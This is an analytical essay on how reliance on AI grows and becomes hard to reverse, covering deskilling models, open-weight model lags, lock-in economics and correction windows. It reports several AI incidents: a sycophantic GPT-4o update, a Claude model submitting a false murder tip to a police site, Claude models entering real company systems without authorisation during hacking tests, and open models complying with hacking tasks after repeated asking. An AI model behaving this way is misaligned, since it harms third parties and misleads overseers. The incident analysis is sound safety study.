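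Recovery is difficult because learning needs both skill and practice. When human skill, H, is close to zero, the learning term is tiny. Low skill also makes the AI look much better by comparison, so people keep delegating and never get the practice they need.

The claim that the loss is practically irreversible is weaker than it looks. Park and colleagues give recovery times of 78 steps in one place and 2,000 in another, and write that a society that had delegated for a decade would need "centuries" to recover. In their first equation, with the AI switched off, it takes about 92 steps to go from no skill to half of full skill, while losing half under full delegation takes 23. Relearning therefore takes about four times as long as forgetting in this model, so the main obstacle to recovery is that people won't stop using the AI. Recovery takes only 28 steps if ε is 0.25 instead of 0.01. Park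 and colleagues expect training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships to keep ε high, so an organisation that closes its training programme makes any later recovery slower.

The model's forgetting rates come from data, but most of the other values are assumptions:

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| β, forgetting | 0.03 per step in simulations | Assumed, within a range fitted to studies of students, colonoscopists, GPS users and pilots |
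| α, learning | 0.05 per step in simulations | Assumed; a fit to school test scores in 15 countries gave 0.013 |
| ε, relearning from nothing | 0.01 | Assumed |
| γ and δ, response to AI and to other people | 0.5 each | Assumed |
| Share of tasks AI can do | 70% | Assumed |
| K, AI's ability | 0.86 for GPT-4, 0.96 for GPT-4.1 | Scores on four benchmarks, relative to experts |

Each of the four forgetting rates was fitted to a single estimate of how much skill people had lost, and one of these estimates comes from the disputed Polish study. A step also has no fixed duration, so 92 steps could mean two years or a lifetime.

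Another problem with the threshold is that, by the paper's own measure, GPT-4 crossed it in March 2023. Three years later, AI still did most of the work in only about 1% of American working time, according to the rough estimate given earlier. Either the collapse is slow to start, or high benchmark scores don't lead people to delegate as the second equation predicts. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis and ask for randomised trials that vary people's access to AI and track their skills over time, which would measure α and β directly.

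### When a lost skill does no harm

People have lost many skills without regretting it. Satellite navigation has weakened people's sense of direction, and few can do long division as quickly as a clerk of 1950 could. Park and colleagues classify calculators as safe because they replace only a narrow skill. Calculators are also cheap and almost always right, many companies make them, and nobody can switch them all off remotely, so a fallback for them would be a waste of money.

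People can also use the time they save to learn something else. Park and colleagues tested this in a two-skill version of their model. Total skill rose slightly when AI could do only one of the skills and people moved all their freed time to the other, but both skills collapsed when AI could do both.

Hosted AI is currently less reliable than a calculator. Its suppliers change it often, governments and companies have withdrawn it at short notice, and its mistakes are harder to spot. A firm can reasonably let its staff lose a skill if several independent systems do the task well and a failure would do little harm. Drafting routine letters probably meets both conditions already, but reading cancer scans does not.

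### Practice without AI

To keep pilots' skills from fading, the US Federal Aviation Administration has issued safety alerts, the first in 2013, that recommend more manual flying when the workload is low. Other professions could also keep their workers in practice. *Managing the Human Fallback* lists several methods, such as requiring trainees to complete a minimum number of cases unaided before they get access to AI, or having workers commit to a judgement before they see the AI's answer.

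In simulations by Park and colleagues with K set to 0.9, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI raised their final skill from 0.16 to 0.31, still less than a third of full skill. Requiring two fifths raised it to 0.53. One AI-free workday a week may therefore be too little, although the exact figures depend on the model's assumptions.

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes deskilling as the easiest kind of skill loss to treat in principle, because treatment requires only restoring the practice that AI displaced. There is little direct evidence that this reverses deskilling caused by AI. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, said that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now", according to the article Scientific American republished. The Polish doctors did nearly half their examinations without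 AI, yet their detection rate fell. If the cause was lower effort, more unaided work may not help unless somebody also checks the results.

### How many years each route takes

If the fitted forgetting rates held steady, colonoscopists would lose half their skill in about eight months of AI use, GPS users in six years and pilots in 29. The first figure is hard to believe given the Norwegian results. A more reasonable guess is a few years for demanding mental skills, and ten or more for routines practised for most of a career.

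The table gives rough estimates of how long each route takes to remove the fallback in an organisation that uses AI heavily and does nothing to prevent the loss.

| Route | First signs | Fallback mostly gone | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced workers get rusty | Months | 3 to 10 years or more | Weeks to months of practice |
| Newcomers do not learn | Weeks | 5 to 10 years, as they take over from trained staff | Years of training |
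| Organisations stop training | 1 to 2 years, in hiring figures | 5 to 15 years in one firm, about 20 in a profession | Up to a decade, longer if few teachers remain |

The routes also speed each other up. A firm whose experts are out of practice has fewer people who can teach, and one with no trainees has less reason to keep its experts in practice. People who started work just after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 have been in their jobs for about four years, and some of them already train others. An employer could test their skills by giving a sample of staff some ordinary work without AI each year and comparing the results of those who learned before 2023 with the results of those who learned later.

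## When reliance becomes irreversible

A profession that still had teachers could probably rebuild a lost skill in a decade or so, although Park and colleagues describe dependence beyond their skill threshold as irreversible. By contrast, nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Irreversibility therefore varies with how much of a change people can undo, how long that takes and what they have to give up. The test in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is whether delegation "remains reversible in practice", not whether people keep a formal right to end it.

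In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) grades the reversibility of 15 developments that could stop governments from restraining AI. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model; six as difficult, including society's dependence on AI; and four as reversible, including the political influence of AI companies. These grades are one researcher's judgement, and his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours strict limits on AI development. The order is still plausible, because a government can overrule a lobby and retrain a workforce over some years, but it can't collect every copy of a released model.

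Reliance on AI can become hard to reverse for at least three reasons. Copies of a model may exist that nobody can take back. A system may become more useful to each user as others adopt it, which makes it hard for one user to leave while the others stay. And people who benefit from the system may have the power to prevent its removal.

### Copies that nobody can recall

The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, so they fit on a portable hard drive. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but Barnett notes that a few chips are enough to run it afterwards. A government that inspected every large data centre would still miss many machines that could run a downloaded copy. Smaller models can run almost anywhere, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough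 for a consumer graphics card match a frontier model's performance within a year of its release.

A developer that publishes weights also loses its means of detecting misuse, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Training a model before release to refuse dangerous requests offers little protection. Refusals hardly hindered AISI's tests of recent open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model, occasionally refused a hacking task, but complied after the testers asked again a few times.

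Some of this irreversibility begins before release. Training a large model spreads many copies of its weights across different chips, and developers save more copies during training. A company could delete them all and still be unable to prove it to a rival government. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. The possibility that copies survive matters a great deal for a capability that is dangerous even if only a few people have it, but hardly at all for an ordinary fault, such as an error in a scan-reading tool that hospitals have stopped using.

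Copies of an old open model keep its capabilities available, but most users will probably still move to a better model, much as they would with hosted models. The lasting problem is people who want the old version because of its fault, such as criminals who have found a model that will help them.

### How long a capability stays under control

A developer can withdraw a hosted model at any time, but it can withdraw the capability only while no open model has it. The lag between closed and open models therefore roughly limits how long a developer, or a government acting through it, can control a capability.

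In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes each open model's score on a general index and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison for every day in a period and averages the results. AISI compares models only on hacking tasks.

| Ability | Measured by | Period | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, best open model | Raschka | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
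| General, best American open model | Raschka | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| General, average | Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking | AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The best open model in December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It was 64 days behind closed models when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. Lags measured on release day make open models look closer than they usually are. Epoch AI counts an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. Its average lag rises to six months if the open model has to score higher.

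Open models haven't clearly been catching up with closed ones. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind in December 2026. Epoch AI's average lag was three months from 2023 to October 2025, and slightly longer in early 2026. In hacking, AISI found that the lag had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months seen through most of 2025. However, its 2026 figure comes from only two open models, and it warns that open models may not match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, judged that one of the two, GLM-5.2, was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

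Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true lag may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more closely to the public ones. Leading companies also hold back some of their best models. The second reason matters less for withdrawal, because the public can't come to rely on an unreleased model.

The period of control can be short, as it was with Fable 5, which launched in June 2026. Less than five months later, people could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher than Fable 5 on Raschka's index. Even if the US government had kept Fable 5 off the market permanently, people could still have had a model of similar general ability by November. That model might not have matched Fable 5 at hacking, where the measured lag is longer.

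An open model can also be much cheaper to use. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Defenders have only a few months to prepare before capabilities like these become available without the same safeguards.

### Falling costs spread a capability anyway

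A capability would spread even if nobody published or stole a model's weights, because it gets cheaper to build. In 2017, training a program to recognise the objects in a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5. Such savings come from better chips and better algorithms. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) shows that these savings have two effects: more people can afford to train a model of a given ability (the access effect), and everyone can train a better model for the same money (the performance effect).

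Suppose a capability costs $1 billion to build today and better algorithms divide the cost by three each year. A company with $50 million could build it after 2.7 years, and a group with $1 million after 6.3 years. Barnett reports estimates of this yearly factor ranging from three to 60. At 60, the waits would be about 9 months and 20 months. In both cases, a company that keeps spending $1 billion stays well ahead, because the same savings improve its own models. It can still buy 20 times as much computing as the company with $50 million.

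Open weights make most of this waiting unnecessary. A group with $1 million doesn't have to wait six years to train its own model if it can download an equivalent one within six months. A developer that keeps its weights private can still publish them later, but it can't undo their release once they're public.

The model assumes that each group's spending stays the same and that everyone benefits equally from new methods. In practice, the largest developers have raised their spending faster than others and keep some of their methods secret, so their lead may be larger than the model implies. They are therefore likely to be the first to encounter a dangerous capability. Pilz and colleagues want them to test for such capabilities, tell governments what they find, and use their better models for defence before others catch up.

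A lead in capability doesn't always help the defender. A very capable model for predicting protein shapes may not find a cure for a poison that somebody designed with a weaker model. A lead is also worth less once extra capability stops being useful. By the early 2000s, programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy, so even the best-funded developers had little left to improve. Some harmful uses may also reach the point where extra capability hardly helps. If an older open model already writes scam emails that fool most readers, it is nearly as dangerous as a newer model that writes better ones.

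### How early adopters tip a market

Businesses can become locked in to hosted models, even though they hold no copies of them, because some technologies become more valuable as more people adopt them. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopaedia article on economic history, gives the example of railway gauges. A gauge is more useful to a railway when more of its connecting lines use it. An AI system can similarly become more valuable as more workers learn to use it and more software connects to it.

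The standard model of this process is by the economist Brian Arthur. He described it in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and published the best-known version in 1989. Users arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses between two technologies, A and B:

value of A = a + r × n_A

value of B = b + r × n_B

Here a and b are what each technology by itself is worth to the user, n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already adopted them, and r is the value that each earlier adopter adds. Both a and b vary from user to user.

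Suppose 100 hospitals each choose between two scan-reading systems, A and B. Half of them value A at 20 and B at 15, and the other half value A at 15 and B at 22. B is better overall, with an average value of 18.5 compared with 17.5 for A. Each hospital that adopts a system raises that system's value by 2 for the hospitals that choose later.

If the first four hospitals to choose happen to prefer A, all four will buy it. The fifth prefers B, but A is now worth 15 + 2 × 4 = 23 to it and B only 22, so it buys A too. That increases A's lead, so every later hospital also buys A. The market has settled on the worse system because of the order in which the first few hospitals chose.

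A wins for good once it is four customers ahead, even if B made some of the earlier sales, and B wins once it is three ahead. If hospitals of both kinds are equally likely to arrive next, A has a 3/7 chance (about 43%) of taking the market. If r were zero, each hospital would buy the system it preferred, and the order of arrival would make no difference.

Correcting the outcome costs more with every sale. After four sales, a discount of just over 1 would get the next hospital that prefers B to buy B. After 100 sales, the discount would have to exceed 193. These figures are for a hospital acting alone. If all 100 switched together, they would keep the benefit of using the same system and gain 100 in total, minus the cost of switching. This kind of lock-in is therefore partly a coordination problem, which a regulator or a large buyer can sometimes solve.

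In Arthur's model, customers choose once and never reconsider, which describes hosted AI poorly. A business can reconsider its supplier whenever a contract ends, and the Pentagon replaced one in about seven months. Customers may also gain little from other people's adoption when rival AI systems can follow the same plain-language instructions. Pilz and colleagues expect that gain to be larger where a company builds its AI into products people already use, as Google did with its search engine and office software. Arthur's model covers only the choice between one system and another, so it doesn't explain why people would be unable to give up AI altogether.

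### The dispute over the keyboard

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David described in 1985. QWERTY went on sale with Remington typewriters in the 1870s. Offices bought QWERTY machines because typists already knew the layout, which gave new typists a reason to learn it. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, and David cited US Navy experiments in which its extra speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work. Hardly anyone switched, which David attributed largely to the investment that typists and offices had already made in QWERTY.

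The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this account in 1990. They found that the Navy's experiments were badly designed and that Dvorak had probably been involved in them. In a 1956 study for the US government, typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout gained no advantage over QWERTY typists who were given extra practice. If Dvorak's keyboard was hardly better, the market had made no serious mistake. IIASA, the research institute where Arthur wrote his working paper, still describes QWERTY as inefficient and says that VHS videotape beat a better rival, Betamax. Liebowitz and Margolis disputed that example too, because VHS tapes recorded for longer, which mattered to people who wanted to tape a whole film.

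In 1995 they also argued more generally that a lock-in is a market failure only if people knew of a better option and could have moved to it for less than the gain. A choice that turns out badly doesn't count if nobody could have known better at the time. They argued that market failures of this kind are rare, because anyone who spots one can make money by fixing it. In the hospital example, the maker of B could offer its first customers a large discount and recover the money later.

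This argument is good for faults that customers notice and suffer from themselves. If a coding assistant is slow or inaccurate, rivals have a strong reason to help its users switch. The argument is much less convincing when the harm falls on other people, because nobody profits from preventing it. A company whose AI system helps criminals defraud strangers may lose no customers. The argument also leaves out most of the faults that safety work is about, because a harm that nobody could have foreseen does not count as a failure under their definition, though it matters little to the people harmed whether economists would call the system's persistence inefficient.

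### When quality falls as use grows

Arthur's technologies stay equally good however many people use them. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, drops this assumption for people who hand work to an AI system and accept the results with little or no checking. The changed equation is:

U = P(n)/C + rn

U is each user's gain, P is the quality of the results, C is the effort needed to produce them, n is the number of people who work this way, and r is again the gain from each other user. P may rise at first, but it falls once n passes a threshold, because errors spread unnoticed and people lose the ability to spot them.

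Hila gives no numbers, but a simple example shows how the trap could work. Suppose 100 people can either check their AI system's work or accept it unchecked. Checking doubles the effort, so C is 2 instead of 1, but it keeps quality at 10. The quality of unchecked work is also 10 if only a few people skip checking, but it falls to 4 if everyone does. Let r be 0.02.

If everyone checks, each person gains 10/2 + 2 = 7. Anyone who then stops checking gains about 10, so people stop. Once everyone has stopped, each person gains only 4/1 + 2 = 6. They would all be better off if everyone resumed checking, but a person who resumed alone would gain about 5. Hila calls this a prisoner's dilemma, where each person's best choice leaves everybody worse off.

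The result depends on r. If r is 0.1, careful users gain 15 each and anyone who stops checking gains about 10, so a careful group keeps checking. A careless group also stays as it is, so the outcome depends on how careful people are at the start, much as in Arthur's model.

Rules can also change the outcome. In the first version of the example, a penalty of 4 for unchecked work is enough to make checking the better choice, whatever everyone else does. Hila expects institutions to develop such rules as the effects of poor checking become visible, and thinks a persistent minority of careful users could also prevent a complete collapse in standards. The argument is theoretical, and nobody has estimated the threshold at which quality would begin to fall. Its main contribution is showing that an AI system could become harder to leave and less reliable at the same time.

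### Whether AI lock-in has begun

In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kim, Lee and colleagues argue that AI lock-in is already emerging for individuals, society and nations. They define it as excessive reliance that erodes people's skills, makes them less able to function independently and leaves systems vulnerable when AI fails. They draw on detailed scenarios, from individual loss of skill to failures of national infrastructure. These can show how lock-in might develop, but establishing that it has developed requires other evidence.

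There is some evidence of reduced effort and weaker learning in individuals, but little evidence that the damage lasts. The Week's *‘Deskilling’* quotes a further objection, that the Polish colonoscopy study did not follow individual doctors to see whether their skills had declined.

The claim about society is the weakest of the three. A few critical firms may depend heavily on AI, but by the rough estimate given earlier, it does most of the work in only about 1% of American working time, so society as a whole could probably still manage without it.

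The best evidence at the national level is the Pentagon's slow change of AI supplier. The Pentagon depended on its old supplier but managed to leave. Nobody has tested whether it could give up AI altogether.

Kim and colleagues are right that dependence is growing, and in some places it is already serious. The evidence so far doesn't support the stronger claim that it is irreversible. They seem to accept this when they urge people to act before dependence becomes "entrenched and irreversible".

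*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) makes a narrower, more testable claim. It defines lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief, and models people and AI systems that learn from each other. In the model, errors take hold when (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, where N is the number of agents and the two λs measure how much people and AI systems trust each other. With 101 agents, a trust of 0.1 in each direction is enough to reach the threshold. Simulated groups moved towards the truth when this product was 0.9, but all 15 simulations settled on a false belief when it was 1.1. The paper proposes loss of diversity in a group's beliefs as a measurable warning sign. A similar measure, such as the share of staff who can still do a task without AI, would make claims about dependence easier to test.

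### Who can block a removal

Users can often leave a system more easily together than one by one, but somebody has to organise the move, and those who benefit from the system may try to prevent it. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, as they already do against regulation, and thinks they may use their own systems to influence public opinion. He mentions that one AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked critics. Much of the investment in data centres is also a bet that AI will keep improving, so investors have a reason to oppose limits. The public may also oppose limits if AI brings medical advances or becomes part of people's personal lives.

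AI companies have had little success resisting governments so far. Anthropic could not prevent the suspension of Fable 5 or its own removal from the Pentagon. Users persuaded OpenAI to restore GPT-4o, but this only delayed its removal. All of these disputes were about particular models that had good substitutes. A government that tried to take a general capability away from hospitals, banks and its own army would face many more opponents, some of them within the government.

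*Position* (Kulveit, 2025), a paper on the gradual disempowerment of humanity, describes a more extreme possibility. As AI takes over more of the work that keeps economies and states running, people could gradually lose influence over those institutions until the loss is effectively irreversible. No existing case comes close to this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats such an outcome as avoidable and recommends independent fallback systems, people who keep their expertise, and transition plans that organisations have tested.

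### Leaded petrol and CFCs

Societies have phased out technologies much more entrenched than AI is now. Leaded petrol and CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam) each had powerful producers and hundreds of millions of users. Both are now almost gone, although phasing them out took a long time.

| Product | First clear warning | End of general use | Years between |
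|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol for cars, United States | 1922 | 1996 | 74 |
| Leaded petrol for cars, worldwide | 1922 | 2021 | 99 |
| CFCs, richer countries | 1974 | 1996 | 22 |
| CFCs, poorer countries | 1974 | 2010 | 36 |

People foresaw the effects of leaded petrol before it went on sale, though Collingridge was right that nobody could have foreseen them in 1908. A scientist at the US Public Health Service warned in 1922 that adding lead to petrol would endanger public health. Sales began in 1923, and in 1924 several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning. The manufacturer stopped selling it for about a year, then resumed when a government committee found no good grounds for a ban. Industry paid for most of the research on the additive's safety over the next four decades.

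Substitutes existed from the start. The additive's inventor, Thomas Midgley, had shown that alcohol also stopped engines from knocking, but lead was cheaper and more profitable. In the 1970s, carmakers came to need lead-free fuel because lead ruins the catalytic converters they fitted to meet new American limits on exhaust fumes. General Motors, which had helped to found the company that sold the additive, now had a strong interest in getting rid of it. Older cars could keep using leaded petrol while they lasted, so the change took more than 20 years but forced few people to replace a car early. Some small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

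Midgley also helped invent CFCs, which entered general use in the 1930s. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, since manufacturers already had cheap alternatives. Refrigerators and air conditioners took much longer because no suitable replacements were ready. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that led to the phase-out. DuPont, the largest producer, had opposed earlier limits but promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs. By then it was developing replacements it could sell. Richer countries ended nearly all production by 1996, only nine years after the treaty.

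The two histories suggest that removing a harmful product quickly requires a good substitute, but that a substitute may not be enough. CFCs disappeared first from the products that were easiest to change. Leaded petrol had a workable alternative for half a century, but the companies that could have adopted it earned more from lead. Removal became much easier once some of the most powerful companies stood to gain from it. An AI regulator may therefore achieve more by making sure that rival systems are ready and that somebody profits from supplying them than by documenting the harm in more detail.

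Ending the use of leaded petrol and CFCs did not undo their effects. Lead from old exhaust fumes is still in the soil, and some CFCs stay in the air for about a century. Scientists don't expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover until the 2060s. A faulty AI system could also leave lasting damage after it is removed, for example if it had led a hospital to miss one kind of tumour for years.

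Like both products, hosted AI comes from a few companies that have to keep supplying it. Governments could set those companies a deadline, as they did for the makers of CFCs. Open weights are much harder to phase out, because a copied model never runs out. Drivers had to keep buying leaded petrol, so closing the factories eventually ended its use. Cheating is also harder to detect with open weights, because no instrument can find a copied model the way scientists found illegal CFC production. When CFC levels fell more slowly than expected after 2012, they measured the gas in the air and traced much of that production to eastern China.

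## Estimating the time left for correction

Governments had decades to correct leaded petrol and CFCs. An AI system may allow much less time, depending on how fast people come to depend on it, how long its faults go unnoticed and how long a remedy takes. A subtraction combines the three:

correction window = time until dependence passes an acceptable level − time to notice the fault − time to fix or withdraw the system

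This estimate is a rough way to express the evidence on diffusion, dependence and repair in terms of time. It isn't an established formula, and nobody seems to have measured a correction window for any AI system. The noticing stage ends when somebody with the power to act accepts that the fault is real. The fixing stage ends when users have a corrected system or an adequate replacement, which may never happen with open weights.

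The result is the time to spare. If it is negative, people will depend on the system too heavily before a remedy arrives, so somebody had to catch the fault before release.

### A worked example

Suppose an insurer's claims department starts using a new model that has a hidden fault. AI does 10% of the department's work at this point, and the insurer decides it can accept a share of up to 40%. If it cuts staff as AI takes over their work, losing the AI at 10% would increase the remaining staff's workload by a ninth, which overtime might cover, but losing it at 40% would increase their workload by two thirds.

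On a logistic curve, the time needed to go from a share p to a share q is

t = (1/b) × [ln(q/(K − q)) − ln(p/(K − p))]

where K is the ceiling and b the speed, as in Griliches's study of hybrid corn. Assume a ceiling of 80% and a speed of 0.8 a year. Then ln(0.4/0.4) is 0 and ln(0.1/0.7) is about −1.95, so t is 1.95/0.8, or about 2.4 years. If noticing and fixing the fault take a year between them, the correction window is 1.4 years.

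Doubling the speed to 1.6 halves t to 1.2 years and leaves a window of 0.2 years, about eleven weeks. The window shrinks by much more than half because noticing and fixing still take a year. Above a speed of about 1.95, the insurer has no window.

The assumed speed of 0.8 is too fast for the American economy as a whole. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of working hours in which people used AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. With a ceiling of 80%, that is a speed of about 0.3 a year, and including the fall to 5.3% in August would lower it further. But one department can move much faster than a country. By Anthropic's own ratings, Claude went from leading less than 1% of the company's research and development work to leading 26% in six months, which implies a speed of at least 7 a year.

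| Speed per year | Where it comes from | Years from 10% to 40% | Window if noticing and fixing take a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Hours of AI use, American workers | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | Headline uptake, American firms | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| 0.8 | Assumed in the example | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 1.6 | Twice the example | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 7 | Work led by Claude at Anthropic | 0.3 | −0.7 |

The ceiling is uncertain too. If it is 50% instead of 80%, going from 10% to 40% takes 3.5 years at a speed of 0.8. If it is below 40%, the department never reaches its limit.

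### What happens if headline uptake goes into the formula

Suppose a survey finds that 50% of the claims staff use AI, and a manager enters this as the current intensity. Since ln(0.5/0.3) is about 0.51, the formula puts the department 0.64 years past its limit. Subtracting another year for noticing and fixing the fault gives a window of −1.6 years. The manager would conclude that it was too late and might drop checks that could still have caught the fault in time. With the correct intensity of 10%, the department is still 1.4 years from its limit.

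The same mistake is easy to make with national figures. In May 2026, 45% of American workers used AI for their jobs, which is above the example's limit. But Bick and colleagues asked nearly 14,000 workers which of their main tasks they used AI for. Among the workers who did a given task, the share using AI for it reached 50% for fewer than 3% of tasks and 70% for none.

A company-wide average can mislead in the other direction. An insurer that uses AI only for claims, for example, might have an average of 2%. An estimate based on that average would put the limit years away, even if the claims department passed its own limit long ago.

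### How long it takes to notice a fault

The rollback of a flattering version of GPT-4o is the best-documented quick correction. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives with each conversation), which removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and it finished about 24 hours later, about five days after the release began.

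The correction could have come even sooner, because OpenAI had some warning before the release. Several expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured flattery, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

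This fault was unusually easy to notice because it affected the tone of ordinary conversations and ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. Faults that appear only occasionally take longer to notice. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that Anthropic had instructed the model to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out.

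The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them 81 days later, on 7 October. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) confirms the date. Anthropic may have found the tip before it told the police, so 81 days is an upper limit on how long noticing took. The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, which prevented any harm to the investigation but also meant that nobody in Philadelphia had a reason to complain.

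Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of misbehaviour, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites. Anthropic judged that the known cases had minimal impact. Fortune reported that the company was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, so the fix was still under way in October, and it may reduce the problem without ending it.

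More serious incidents also went unnoticed for months. In tests of their hacking ability, Claude models gained access to real companies' systems without permission. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no connection to the internet, but a configuration mistake had given them access to it. The earliest cases then known dated from April 2026. Anthropic began reviewing its records about three months later, on 23 July, and stopped all such tests the same day.

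Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did, and missed a case, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In August, the company came across another set of transcripts while preparing material for METR and found an incident from January. Anthropic had held the evidence for about seven months but hadn't searched the right records. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, which turned up no further cases as serious.

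These Anthropic cases all happened in testing or internal use, so they show how quickly a developer can find misbehaviour in its own records. Detection could be faster or slower when customers use the model. Far more people are watching, but the developer may have less access to what happened, and a hospital or insurer may not know which mistakes came from the model.

Harms that build up across a whole population take the longest to confirm. Bengio and colleagues describe several studies, all published after January 2025, which found that employment had fallen among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, while it had held steady or grown among older workers in the same occupations. The decline seems to have begun in late 2022, so the evidence took more than two years to appear. It was still mixed in early 2026, because national studies in Denmark and the United States had found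 no clear link between AI and total employment.

These results can all be true, since a fall in hiring among one group hardly changes the total. The cause is harder to establish because most of the studies lack data on who uses AI. They rely instead on estimates of which occupations AI could affect, and those estimates can be badly wrong. Bick and colleagues found that 16.8% of medical secretaries used AI, when one estimate had predicted 61%. If the decline is real and AI caused it, developers can't reverse it by restoring an earlier model.

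| Fault or harm | Began | Time to notice | Time to fix or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in GPT-4o | April 2025 | 3 days | About 2 more days |
| False tip to police | July 2026 | Up to 81 days | New training under way in October |
| Unauthorised access in hacking tests | April 2026 | About 3 months | Hours |
| Earlier case of the same kind | January 2026 | About 7 months | Tests already stopped |
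| Fewer jobs for young workers | Late 2022 | Over 2 years, and still disputed | No remedy yet |

With hosted models, most of the delay in correcting a fault seems to come from noticing it, because the developer can often act within days once it knows. Correction can take much longer when customers have built the model into other systems. The Pentagon needed just over seven months to replace Claude after the decision to do so. The one year assumed in the insurer's case is therefore reasonable for a fault that takes a few months to notice and then requires a change of supplier, but far too long for a fault like GPT-4o's.

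The table probably understates how long it takes to notice a fault, because it includes only faults that have been found. Some of those that take longest to notice may still be undiscovered.

### Rough estimates for five areas

The next table applies the formula to five areas of AI use. All figures are in years from the first real use of a new capability in that area. They are judgements based on the evidence so far, not measurements. The lowest window in each row combines the fastest growth in dependence with the slowest remedy, and the highest combines the slowest growth with the fastest remedy. The true figure is therefore more likely to be in between.

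| Area | Until dependence is too high | To notice and fix | Correction window | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 1 to 4 | 0.1 to 1 | 0 to 4 | Moderate |
| Office work | 3 to 8 | 0.5 to 2 | 1 to 7.5 | Low to moderate |
| Medicine | 3 to 10 | 1 to 5 | −2 to 9 | Low |
| Defence | 1 to 3 | 0.7 to 2 | −1 to 2 | Low |
| Companionship | 0.3 to 1.5 | Under 0.1 to 3 | −3 to 1.5 | Low |

The best evidence comes from software. Bengio and colleagues report that coding assistants came into widespread use among developers within one to four years of release. Daniotti and colleagues (*Who is using AI to code?*, 2025) trained a program to recognise AI-generated code in 80 million contributions to public projects. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) reports that by the end of 2024, AI wrote 29 to 30% of the Python functions (short, self-contained pieces of code) that American contributors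 published. If we guess that AI wrote 5% of them two years earlier, the speed was about 1.1 a year. At that speed, the share would rise from 10% to 40% in less than two years.

AI can write a large share of the code and still be replaceable. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* cites evidence that experienced developers keep control of the design and the most important coding decisions. Programmers can also switch between several good rival tools, and many faults show up as soon as somebody runs the code. But security holes can go unnoticed for months in a program that otherwise works perfectly, and they are the main reason for allowing up to a year.

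For office work, the share of American working hours in which people use AI would take about three years to rise from 6.3% to 40% at a speed of 0.8, or eight years at 0.3. This range may be too short, because people still do much of the work in those hours themselves. Small and medium-sized firms, which Bengio and colleagues say employ 60% of the world's workers, also often lack the expertise and money to adopt AI quickly. On the other hand, Bick and colleagues found that workers who had used AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks, so use per worker may keep rising after the share of workers using AI has levelled off. Faults can take a long time to notice, because a misleading summary or a poor forecast doesn't crash like a faulty program.

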